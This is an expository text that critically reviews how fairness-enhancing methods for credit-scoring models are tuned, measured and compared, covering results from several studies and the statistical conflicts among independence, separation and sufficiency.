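Most processors have settings the analyst must choose, such as the weight of the fairness penalty in the prejudice remover. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on data held back for this purpose. They can define "best" by utility, by the criterion the processor was built for, or by the criterion they will use to judge it.

Kozodoi and colleagues tuned for profit, so for the prejudice remover they tried eight penalty weights from 1 to 150 and kept the most profitable. The published result therefore shows how fair the method is at its most profitable setting. If heavier penalties reduce profit, this rule favours lighter ones, and the method might be capable of much smaller fairness gaps. Reweighing, the equalized odds processor and Platt scaling had no settings to tune in this study, so they could not be adjusted for profit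 in the same way, which may make them look less profitable relative to the other methods.

Tuning each processor for its own criterion does not control how it scores on the others. A lender who wants separation would learn most from a study that tuned every processor for separation as far as its settings allow. The researchers would have to repeat the tuning for each criterion. They would also have to set a minimum level of utility, because a model that approves everyone has no gap in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

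Methods that can target several criteria add to the work because a separate version can be trained for each target. The credit-scoring study includes three such methods among its eight processors, and training every version would bring the total to twelve. The published results have one row for each of the eight processors.

Tuning matters for the baseline as well. According to *FairPrep*, much of the variability that earlier studies saw in the effects of fairness processors came from a lack of tuning. In the most thorough test of this point so far, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared 13 methods with an unconstrained model on seven image classification datasets. For every method and the unconstrained model, they searched over two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights), several learning rates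 and other settings on each dataset. The project used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

They first chose a baseline by plotting each candidate's accuracy on the two groups and taking the one closest to the ideal point, where each group has the best accuracy that any candidate achieved for it. For each fairness method, they then looked for models that were more accurate than the baseline for both groups and took the one with the smallest accuracy gap between groups. If there was none, they accepted a model that was more accurate for the worse-off group but less accurate for the other. If there was no such model either, they took the one closest to the baseline among those that were less accurate for both groups. They averaged the results over five runs.

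Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. The choice of optimizer alone could shift both accuracy and fairness, and the better optimizer differed between datasets, so a study that uses one optimizer for every method may favour some methods by accident. Tan and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks on these grounds, including Han and colleagues' for insufficient tuning and Defrance and colleagues' for fixed settings. They also tested large vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found that bigger versions were more accurate on average but did not consistently have smaller fairness gaps.

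The recommended method is RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed for fairness. It improved overall performance on all seven datasets and performance for the worst-off group on six. However, the gap between groups grew on five of the seven, mostly by less than a percentage point. RandAugment is therefore better suited to improving performance for the worst-off group than to making performance equal across groups.

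The selection rule also makes the benchmark less informative about other criteria. It is based on accuracy for each group, not selection rates or error rates, so the results for independence and separation come from models that were not chosen to meet those criteria. Even so, one penalty method, GapReg, raised the separation score on a dataset of celebrity photographs from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100, while accuracy fell by about one point. Someone who wanted separation might gladly accept that trade-off, and tuning for separation might have produced a better one.

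Whatever the target, the final scores must come from data not used for tuning. When Tan and colleagues selected the models, one method, DFR, beat the baseline for both groups on all seven datasets, but on the test images it did so on only two. Across all methods, only slightly more than half of the selected models stayed in the category they were selected for.

### Absolute or percentage change

A study can report a change in a gap in percentage points or as a percentage of the unconstrained model's gap. The two can give opposite impressions. In the results of Kozodoi and colleagues, the equalized odds processor widened the sufficiency gap on each of these six datasets:

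| Dataset | Applicants | Gap before, points | Gap after, points | Change, points | Change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 14.45 | 25.14 | +10.69 | +74 |
| Bene | 3,123 | 8.25 | 24.85 | +16.60 | +201 |
| Taiwan | 23,531 | 2.78 | 6.18 | +3.40 | +122 |
| UK | 30,000 | 1.41 | 2.25 | +0.84 | +60 |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | 8.29 | 12.14 | +3.85 | +46 |
| GMSC | 150,000 | 1.21 | 2.40 | +1.19 | +98 |

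The processor widened the gap by a larger percentage on GMSC than on German, although the increase in points was nine times as large on German. The GMSC percentage is high only because the unconstrained model had almost no gap on that dataset, and a gap of 2.4 points would still satisfy many lenders.

Averaging the percentage changes makes this worse. The published average for this processor and criterion is a deterioration of 408%, twice the highest figure in the table. A few results with baseline gaps close to zero probably caused this, since each can contribute an enormous percentage. Percentages are useful when the baseline gap is large and stable and the lender wants to know what share of it a method removes. Otherwise, a study should report the change in points, along with the gap before and after.

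An average of changes in points also depends on how a study weights its datasets. With the six datasets weighted equally, the average increase is 6.1 points, but German and Bene, the two smallest, account for three quarters of the total increase. The median is 3.6 points, and the average weighted by number of applicants is 2.1 points. The equally weighted average estimates what a lender might expect on another dataset like these, while the applicant-weighted average describes the typical applicant in this collection. A lender would do better to look first at the dataset most like its own.

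### How much independent evidence a study contains

A study with 140 results per method provides less evidence than 140 independent results would, because many of its results share data. In the credit-scoring study, any two of the five training sets for a dataset have three of their four folds in common, and all five models are evaluated on the same test set. If that test set happens to contain an unusual group of young applicants, every result for that dataset will be affected. Random splits also overlap. Two random training sets that each take 70% of the data share on average 70% of their members.

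If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n differences has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With five runs and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance of the mean is 0.6σ², three times the 0.2σ² for independent runs. With a thousand runs it is still about 0.5σ². Extra runs on the same data give a more precise estimate for that dataset, but cannot show whether the result would hold on other datasets.

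For a general claim about methods, it is safer to average the runs within each dataset and count each dataset as one observation. The equalized odds processor widened the sufficiency gap on all six datasets in the table. If increases and decreases were equally likely, six changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 32. But datasets can be related too, as in the benchmark by Han and colleagues, where five are different prediction tasks from the same US census survey.

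To compare many methods at once, researchers often use the Friedman test. They rank the methods from best to worst on each dataset, then average each method's ranks. With k methods, N datasets and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

It is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. A large value indicates that some methods differ, but does not identify them. The Nemenyi test then compares each pair, and two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

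CD = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

where q depends on k and the significance level. A critical difference plot places the methods along a line by average rank and uses a bar to join those that do not differ significantly.

Tan and colleagues applied these tests to 13 models, including the baseline, on seven datasets. At the 5% level, q is about 3.31 and the critical difference is about 6.9 ranks. Average ranks can only lie between 1 and 13, yet a method could rank six places better than the baseline on average without the difference being significant. A bar that joins a fairness method to the baseline in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that the two perform equally. Ranks also ignore the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

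Scoring every method on every criterion multiplies the number of tests. Comparing eight processors with the unconstrained model on three criteria takes 24 tests. If no processor had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%. Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each significant result, but the smallest p-value must still meet the Bonferroni threshold.

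With seven datasets, no processor could pass, because even if it narrowed a gap on all seven, a test based on the signs or ranks of the changes would give a p-value of 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Ten datasets would be just enough. A study with fewer can choose a few main comparisons in advance and present the rest of the grid as description.

### How far results move by chance

Across the 45,079 runs in the benchmark by Han and colleagues, accuracy on tabular and image data settled down during training, while the fairness metrics continued to vary much more from run to run. The researchers also trained the unconstrained model ten times on each dataset, with different splits and random seeds. On German Credit, with groups defined by sex, the gap in equalized odds averaged 14.45 points with a standard deviation of 11.55, so it could easily be 3 points on one split and 26 on another. On Adult, which has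 45 times as many people, the average gap by gender was almost the same, at 14.16 points, but the standard deviation was only 3.12. A 5-point reduction in the gap would therefore be much easier to detect on Adult.

Some popular datasets had little unfairness to remove. In one set of US census data with groups defined by race, the gap in selection rates was 1.35 points with a standard deviation of 1.17, and Han and colleagues advise against using it for fairness tests. Their verdicts depend on the criterion, however. They also advise against using the task of predicting employment with groups defined by gender, where the gap in selection rates was 0.6 points. But the gap in equalized odds on that task was 10.77 points with a standard deviation of 0.20, which makes it a good test for a processor that targets separation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the right metric depends on the application.

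A stronger claim about noise comes from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. For each of ten splits, they drew 101 new training sets from the original one by sampling with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping, and trained a model on each. They then measured how often two of these models agree about the same person. If B₀ of the B models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, this self-consistency is

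SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Self-consistency equals 1 when all 101 models agree and about 0.5 when they split 51 to 50. On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to predict reoffending, random forests had a self-consistency below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test set. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which training set was used.

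Individual models also had very different error rates for the two groups. A study that trains only a few models can therefore start from an unconstrained model with an unusually wide gap. Any retraining would probably narrow that gap, so a processor that did nothing useful could appear to improve fairness. Cooper and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate fairness over many possible models.

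They also report that almost all the tasks they tried were close to fair once they combined many models, without any fairness processor. Adult was one of two exceptions. This conclusion is less secure than the evidence of instability, because their procedure makes no decision when the models disagree too much, and the reported gaps cover only the remaining people. With decision trees on the Taiwan credit data, one version made no decision for 57% of women and 60% of men.

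The error rates in the detailed results also appear to be the wrong ones for testing separation. Each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate, which suggests that they are shares of the whole group. Separation compares rates among people with the same true outcome, and those would not add up this way. The difference can be large. For logistic regression on Texas mortgage applications, the reported false positive rates are 5.6% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2% for others, a gap of 0.6 points. The other figures imply that 29.0% of the first group and 20.3% of the second have the negative outcome. Among those people, the false positive rates are about 19% and 31%, a gap of 11 points. Combining 101 models leaves this gap almost unchanged and only reduces the gap in selection rates from 13.3 to 13.1 points. These results support repeated training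 but do not show that fairness processors are unnecessary for separation or independence.

Repeated training on one dataset does not show whether a result would hold if the population changed slightly. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) infer a causal graph from a dataset and, where the data do not show which way a cause runs, generate one artificial dataset for each possibility. In one version of the Adult dataset, leaving out features other than gender often widened the gap in true positive rates, by up to 15 points, while in another it always narrowed the gap.

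Monjezi and colleagues also tested two post-processors, one that sets a separate threshold for each group and one that combines calibration with equal error rates. In most cases, the post-processors' effect on fairness was not stable between similar datasets. Because the search deliberately looks for pairs of datasets with different results, it shows that a recommendation can fail on similar data but gives little indication of how often a lender would encounter such a failure.

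## What happened when eight credit-scoring processors were scored on three criteria?

Kozodoi and colleagues designed their credit-scoring study to provide the results that single-criterion evaluations leave out. They scored each of eight processors on independence, separation and sufficiency, regardless of which criterion it targeted, and also measured how useful each model remained to a lender.

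The researchers measured usefulness by AUC and by profit per euro. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For profit, they assumed that a lender earns 26.64 cents on each euro it lends to someone who repays, and they charged the lender the same amount for each euro it refuses to someone who would have repaid. They also assumed that when a borrower defaults, the lender has a 55% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing the whole loan, and otherwise loses some amount in between. The average loss over all defaults is 27.5 cents per euro.

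The seven datasets come from a public repository, data-mining competitions and lenders in the Benelux countries and the UK. The researchers divided applicants at age 25 because earlier work on one credit dataset had found the widest difference between age groups at that cutoff. The table's last three columns give the unconstrained model's average gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Applicants | Default rate | Under 25 | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
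|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 30% | 19% | 30.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Bene | 3,123 | 33% | 12% | 35.4 | 27.4 | 8.3 |
| Taiwan | 23,531 | 23% | 14% | 12.1 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| UK | 30,000 | 4% | 20% | 31.1 | 21.4 | 1.4 |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | 26% | 11% | 43.5 | 40.7 | 8.3 |
| GMSC | 150,000 | 7% | 2% | 24.6 | 14.3 | 1.2 |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 8% | 4% | 33.0 | 24.4 | 1.3 |

Approval rates differed between the age groups by 12 to 43 points before any processor was applied. The sufficiency gap was already under 3 points on four datasets, which left little room to reduce it.

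### The average changes

The next table gives each processor's average percentage change relative to the unconstrained model. A positive number is an improvement, so +66.0 under independence means the gap shrank by 66% on average. Bold marks the criteria each processor can target, according to the researchers' catalogue.

| Processor | AUC | Profit | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
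| Reweighing | −3.2 | −23.0 | **+66.0** | +61.2 | −38.2 |
| Disparate impact remover | +0.8 | −10.6 | **+5.3** | +4.5 | −20.0 |
| Prejudice remover | +0.4 | −4.3 | **+11.5** | +9.4 | −202.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2 | −13.9 | +9.4 | **+3.0** | −148.4 |
| Meta fair algorithm | −3.0 | −7.3 | **−7.5** | **−20.9** | **−108.2** |
| Reject option classification | −8.6 | −30.7 | **+74.8** | **+74.6** | −263.5 |
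| Equalized odds processor | −16.2 | −59.7 | +25.8 | **−11.1** | −407.8 |
| Platt scaling | −0.5 | −27.0 | −85.3 | −108.5 | **−85.0** |

Reject option classification improved separation the most, shrinking the gap by 74.6%. Reweighing came second at 61.2%, although it targets independence. Adversarial debiasing, which the catalogue lists under separation, shrank the gap by only 3.0%, and the equalized odds processor, which targets only separation, widened it by 11.1%.

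The same two methods lead on independence. The equalized odds processor is third, ahead of the prejudice remover and the disparate impact remover, which were both built for independence. Every figure for sufficiency is negative, meaning the gap widened. Platt scaling, the only one of the eight built for sufficiency alone, widened it by 85.0%, while reweighing and the disparate impact remover widened it less.

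If each processor had been scored only on the criterion it was designed for, a reader who wanted separation would not have seen how reweighing performed on it. If the researchers had also classed reject option classification under independence, as their catalogue allows, the best separation score shown would have been adversarial debiasing's 3.0%, and the reader could reasonably have concluded that no processor was worth using. If they had classed it under separation, the reader would have found the best performer but still missed reweighing, which gave up 23.0% of profit, compared with 30.7% for reject option classification. A lender that may not use age when making decisions can also use reweighing, because it needs the age groups only for training.

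Platt scaling more than doubled the separation gap, probably because it adjusts each group's scores to match that group's repayment rate. If younger applicants default more often, their scores fall and fewer of them pass the shared cut-off. On the UK data, the gap in approval rates grew from 31 to 68 points.

### The same results in percentage points

Kozodoi and colleagues also published the average gaps for each dataset, so it is possible to check how far the small baselines distort the percentages. Giving the seven datasets equal weight produces these averages:

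| Model | Profit, cents per euro | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap | Datasets with a narrower separation gap | Datasets with a narrower sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4.1 | 30.1 | 22.4 | 5.4 | – | – |
| Reweighing | 3.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Disparate impact remover | 4.2 | 28.8 | 21.5 | 4.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Prejudice remover | 4.5 | 25.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |
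| Adversarial debiasing | 4.5 | 24.7 | 18.4 | 6.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta fair algorithm | 4.2 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 5.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Reject option classification | 3.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Equalized odds processor | 2.2 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Platt scaling | 3.7 | 50.1 | 39.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 3 |

Reject option classification and reweighing still lead on separation, and both narrowed the separation gap on all seven datasets. The sufficiency results change much more. Reweighing narrowed the sufficiency gap on six of the seven datasets and cut the average gap from 5.4 points to 3.7, although Kozodoi and colleagues write that sufficiency is consistently better in the unconstrained model.

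The same runs can produce both this reduction and the published deterioration of 38%. Suppose the gap grows from 0.1 points to 1 in one run and shrinks from 10 points to 3 in another. The percentage improvements are −900% and +70%, which average −415%, while the average gap falls from about 5 points to 2. Platt scaling's loss of 85% also disappears when measured in points, because its average sufficiency gap is the same as the unconstrained model's. But the equalized odds processor and reject option classification did worsen sufficiency, since both widened the gap on every dataset.

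The equalized odds processor does better on separation when changes are measured in points rather than percentages. It narrowed the gap on four datasets, including from 41 points to 4 on PAKDD, and reduced the average gap from 22.4 points to 17.1. The published loss comes mainly from Taiwan and GMSC, where the gap roughly doubled.

A method that equalises error rates by design should still have done better than this. One possible cause is that the processor learns its rule from one held-out fold, which on the German dataset contains only about 23 people under 25. Another is that the researchers may have applied a common cut-off to its output. The processor normally determines how many people the lender approves, yet its approval rates here nearly match those of the other methods, which suggests a common cut-off. A rule that equalises error rates at one approval rate need not do so at another.

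Adversarial debiasing's weak result also comes mostly from one dataset, Taiwan. The method narrowed the separation gap on five datasets, including by nearly two thirds on GMSC, but widened it from 8.7 to 22.6 points on Taiwan. Without Taiwan, the average improvement would be about 27%.

The paper's abstract claims that a model can approximately satisfy several criteria at once. In the published percentages, every processor appears to worsen sufficiency, so they support the claim only for independence and separation, which have a correlation of 0.95 across models. Measured in points, reweighing brought all three gaps below 10 on five of the seven datasets. On Home Credit, only the independence gap was above 10, at 12.3 points, and on German all three were above 15. If a gap below 10 points counts as approximately satisfying a criterion, the claim has more support than the main table suggests.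 This does not conflict with the impossibility of meeting all the criteria exactly, since gaps remain. Reweighing also made the models worse at ranking applicants on six of the seven datasets.

### Tuning and baselines

Tuning for profit may have held back the in-processors. The meta fair algorithm got the weakest test, because the researchers tried only minimum ratios between the groups' rates from 0.05 to 0.30. If the constraint applies to approval rates, even the strictest bound, 0.30, would let a lender approve 18% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones. The unconstrained model's average approval rates already met that bound on every dataset. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm deserves no further consideration, but a bound of 0.8 could have produced different results.

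The in-processors also lack a matching baseline, because the unconstrained result is an average over four base models of varying quality. On the Taiwan dataset, that average was an AUC of 0.753, while each of the three in-processors scored about 0.79.

The mismatch makes the prejudice remover's effect on profit hard to judge. The published figure is a 4.3% loss of profit, but in the dataset averages the prejudice remover earns more than the unconstrained model on five of the seven datasets. Neither result isolates the effect of its fairness penalty. Doing so would require comparing it with a logistic regression trained on the same folds without the penalty.

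### What a smaller gap costs

Kozodoi and colleagues shortlist two processors. The prejudice remover keeps most of the profit but requires the lender to replace its scoring model. Reject option classification is easy to add to an existing model and narrows the gaps far more, but it loses 30.7% of profit. They leave out reweighing, although in points it beats reject option classification on both profit and sufficiency and comes close to it on separation.

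The researchers also drew a Pareto frontier for each dataset, because a processor's average does not show the best combinations of profit and fairness available to a lender. Each candidate is one trained model, measured by its profit and separation gap on the test set. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

Along these frontiers, a lender could bring the separation gap below 0.2 for less than one cent of profit per euro. On average, this reduced profit by 4.9% compared with the most profitable model. Closing the gap completely reduced profit by more than 35%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost.

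The cost was low partly because the target was easy to meet. The unconstrained model's average gap was already below 20 points on German, Taiwan and GMSC. Moldovan's credit-scoring study allows only 10 points. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that the law does not require perfect fairness, but the 80 percent rule applies to approval rates and does not set an acceptable gap in error rates.

The frontiers are also optimistic because they show only the best of more than 100 models per dataset, selected using test-set results. Some of these models will have done well partly by luck. A lender has to choose a model before seeing such results, so it would probably have to give up more than 4.9% for the same gap.

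The profit percentages also depend heavily on the approval rate. On Home Credit, where 8% of applicants default, a lender that approved everyone would make about 22 cents per euro by the study's formula. The unconstrained model makes only 3.7 cents, because it refuses 44% of applicants and the formula subtracts a cost for each one who would have repaid. A loss of half a cent is 14% of 3.7 cents but only 2% of 22 cents. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing processors at this approval rate, and a lender with a different cut-off would need to calculate its own costs.

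All of these results concern one sensitive attribute, age, split at 25. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) point out in *The more the merrier*, a follow-up that uses the same eight processors, that lenders usually have to consider several attributes. They combine two attributes into one yes-or-no variable so that a processor designed for one can handle both. With sex and race, an OR rule puts everyone who is a woman or a person of colour into the disadvantaged group, so it cannot distinguish people who face both kinds of discrimination from those who face one. An AND rule includes only women of colour, so it leaves out everyone who faces only one kind. A good result for applicants under 25 therefore does not show how a processor would affect women, or younger women in particular.

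### Twelve methods on a Romanian bank's loans

Moldovan compared 12 methods on the German credit dataset and on a new dataset of 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank. In the new data, 5.7% of borrowers defaulted and about 4% were under 25, the age he used to divide the groups. He used logistic regression as the base model for all the pre-processors and post-processors, but not for the in-processors, which have their own models.

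His five fairness metrics cover independence, separation, equal opportunity and inequality between individuals, but not sufficiency. He also reports profit and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good borrowers the model approves and the share of bad borrowers it refuses, so a model that approves everyone scores 50%.

The table shows six of the methods on the Romanian loans. Each gap is the rate for applicants under 25 minus the rate for older applicants, in percentage points. The false positive gaps are calculated from the other published figures, and the last row is also calculated, for comparison.

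| Method | Selection rate gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Average odds difference | Balanced accuracy | Profit, cents per unit lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −59.1 | −57.4 | −21.6 | −39.5 | 77.6% | 32.1 |
| Reweighing | −12.7 | −14.8 | +9.6 | −2.6 | 76.4% | 31.9 |
| Reject option classification | −1.0 | +3.0 | +27.6 | +15.3 | 71.4% | 31.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −12.8 | −8.6 | −2.2 | −5.4 | 64.5% | 28.9 |
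| Learned fair representations | −4.4 | −5.0 | +3.2 | −0.9 | 57.8% | 28.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | −7.7 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 55.9% | 27.7 |
| Disparate impact remover | −3.5 | −1.1 | −10.7 | −5.9 | 50.7% | 27.0 |
| Approving everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 26.9 |

Three methods met all five of Moldovan's fairness standards on these loans: learned fair representations, the disparate impact remover, and exponentiated gradient reduction. Moldovan notes that this contradicts the expectation that no method can satisfy all the criteria at once. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which Kozodoi and colleagues did not test, is an in-processor that repeatedly retrains a model while changing the penalties for its errors.

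The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because all three methods had lost most of their ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones. The disparate impact remover seems to have approved nearly everyone, about 97% of older applicants and 94% of younger ones. Approving everyone would close every gap in the table. A sufficiency metric would have shown the difference in repayment between approved older and younger applicants.

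How fair reweighing looks depends heavily on the metric. Its average odds difference of −2.6 points is well within Moldovan's tolerance of 10, but that average combines two larger gaps that nearly cancel. Among applicants who would repay, younger people were 14.8 points less likely than older people to get a loan. Among those who would default, younger people were 9.6 points more likely to get one. Some of the small separation gaps reported by Kozodoi and colleagues could hide similar differences.

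Reject option classification lost only 2.5% of profit on the Romanian loans, compared with 30.7% in the earlier study, but the two studies measure profit differently. Moldovan's published figures match profit per unit of money lent, which ignores how much the bank lends. The unconstrained model earns 32.1 cents by that measure, but it approves only about 70% of applicants. If all loans are the same size, it would earn about 22 cents per unit of money requested, less than the 26.9 cents a bank would earn by approving everyone. A small loss on Moldovan's measure is therefore weak evidence that fairness costs a bank little profit.

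Some of the other results are unreliable. Two quite different methods, grid search reduction and calibrated equalized odds, have identical values in every column for the Romanian loans, so at least one row is probably a mistake. Optimized pre-processing was so slow that Moldovan had to cut the data to a handful of features, and it approved nobody under 25. He also found the meta fair algorithm unstable from run to run.

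The German data allow a direct comparison, since both studies divide applicants at 25 and found almost the same separation gap in the unconstrained model:

| Method | Separation gap in Kozodoi and colleagues | Separation gap in Moldovan |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| Reweighing | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 20.9 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 19.0 | 7.1 |
| Reject option classification | 8.8 | 2.2 |

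Reject option classification did best of these methods in both studies, and the prejudice remover did not help in either. The results differ most for adversarial debiasing, which barely changed the gap in one study and removed nearly two thirds of it in the other. Both studies used AIF360, but Kozodoi and colleagues customised the software and chose the settings based on profit, and either decision could have affected the result. The whole dataset has only 190 applicants under 25, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

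## Do the criteria agree enough for one to stand in for the rest?

If every criterion ranked classifiers in the same order, researchers would need to measure only one. The credit-scoring results of Kozodoi and colleagues show partial agreement. Measured in points, their eight processors and the unconstrained model rank in the same order on independence and separation, but in a different order on sufficiency. In theory, however, all three criteria conflict whenever the groups have different outcome rates.

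### Why the criteria conflict

The base rate, p, is the share of a group with the good outcome. In the lending example it is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Chouldechova showed in 2017 that, for any classifier, one identity relates a group's base rate to its positive predictive value (PPV) and error rates.

The identity follows from counting the approved applicants. A share p × TPR of the group would repay and gets a loan, and a share (1 − p) × FPR would default and gets a loan. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among those approved is therefore

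(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.25. For group B, it is 0.667 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.20. Both match the false positive rates in the lender's table.

Now suppose the lender raises group B's true positive rate and positive predictive value to group A's level, 83.3% for each. Group B's false positive rate must then be 0.667 × 0.2 × 0.833, or 11.1%, while group A's stays at 25%. Whatever values the two groups share for the first two measures, group A's false positive rate will be 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25 times group B's as long as the lender approves some repayers, so the two rates can be equal only if both are zero.

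Perfect prediction achieves this, and so does a lender that approves only people certain to repay, provided it approves the same share of repayers in each group. But a larger share of the people that lender refuses would have repaid in group A than in the other group. If sufficiency also requires equal repayment rates among those refused, perfect prediction is the only exception.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a numerical example of the trade-off. With one cut-off for both groups, their positive predictive values are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and nearly equalises the false negative rates too. By the identity, the second group's positive predictive value must then fall to about 54%.

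Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a related result independently. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a controversy over the COMPAS risk scores prompted both pieces of work. Kleinberg and his co-authors extended the conflict from decisions to scores. They asked for a score that is calibrated in each group and has the same average among repayers in both groups, and likewise among defaulters. Let x be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to

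y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

The odds are 1.5 in one group and 0.667 in the other, so the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Independence conflicts with sufficiency for a similar reason. The positive predictive value is p × TPR divided by the selection rate, so if two groups have equal selection rates and equal predictive values, p × TPR must also be equal. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states that the ratio of the true positive rates must then be the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. In the lending example, group B's true positive rate would have to be 1.5 times group A's. Since group B's rate cannot exceed 100%, the lender would have to refuse at least a third of the repayers in group A.

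Independence also conflicts with separation. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the gap in selection rates into three parts:

selection gap = p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

For the lender, the parts are 5, 2 and 11 points, which add up to the 18-point gap in the table. The 11-point part comes from the difference in base rates, and it is the only part that remains if separation holds exactly. That is why the equalized odds processor left a selection-rate gap of about 10.6 points after equalising the error rates.

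The criteria can also diverge when the lender changes nothing, because base rates depend on who applies. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about defendants: a group's false positive rate falls if the group gains members who would not reoffend and whom the court releases. Suppose 40 more people from group B apply for loans, all of whom would default, and the lender refuses them all. Group B's false positive rate falls from 20% to 12% and its selection rate from 42% to 30%, while its true positive rate and positive predictive value stay the same. The gaps in independence and separation therefore widen and those in equal opportunity and sufficiency do not, even though no earlier applicant's decision has changed.

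### How much slack removes the conflict

These results rule out meeting the criteria exactly, but lenders usually tolerate small differences between groups. Suppose the lender refuses two more defaulters in group B, so that it approves 30 repayers and 10 defaulters. Group B then has a true positive rate of 75%, a false positive rate of 16.7% and a positive predictive value of 75%, each 8.3 points below group A's figure. With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender satisfies both separation and sufficiency, despite base rates of 60% and 40%. It still fails independence, because the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points.

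A tighter tolerance requires a much more accurate model. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved an approximate version of their result, in which a score can nearly meet all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. By the equation above, the lender's calibrated score would have to average at least 0.90 among repayers in group A to keep both average scores within 5 points across the groups, and few credit models are that accurate.

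*Fairness Metrics* similarly argues that a classifier can satisfy both independence and sufficiency and keep high true positive rates when the ratio of base rates is near 1. How close to 1 the ratio must be depends on the context.

Credit data often meet this condition because most borrowers repay. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other would repay, the ratio of base rates is 1.06, and the lender could satisfy both independence and sufficiency while approving up to 95% of repayers in the first group. The odds of repayment, however, are 19 and 9, so at equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, the first group's false positive rate would still be 2.1 times the second's. These base rates therefore create a mild conflict between sufficiency and independence but a severe one between sufficiency and separation.

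Low default rates also keep the sufficiency gap small in points, because nearly everyone the lender approves will repay. This helps explain why the three datasets with the lowest default rates had sufficiency gaps below 1.5 points before Kozodoi and colleagues applied any processor.

### The evidence that criteria move together

Kozodoi and colleagues computed Spearman rank correlations, which compare how models rank on two measures, and averaged them over their seven datasets. A positive correlation means models that do better on one measure tend to do better on the other.

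| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.95 | – | −0.13 |
| Sufficiency | −0.22 | −0.13 | – |
| Profit | −0.38 | −0.30 | 0.16 |

They conclude that it is "ample to rely on a single fairness criterion" and recommend separation. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues repeat that recommendation for credit scoring.

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of fairness enhancing interventions in machine learning*, also found that many fairness measures "strongly correlate with one another", even though different algorithms tend to favour different formulations of fairness. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports positive correlations among the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates and the average odds difference across bias mitigation methods for tabular data.

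*Software Fairness Dilemma* also suggests why. Larger improvements in fairness came with larger falls in the privileged group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and with larger rises in all three for the other group. A processor that makes approval easier for everyone in a group will tend to approve more of its repayers and more of its defaulters, so the gaps in all three rates shrink together.

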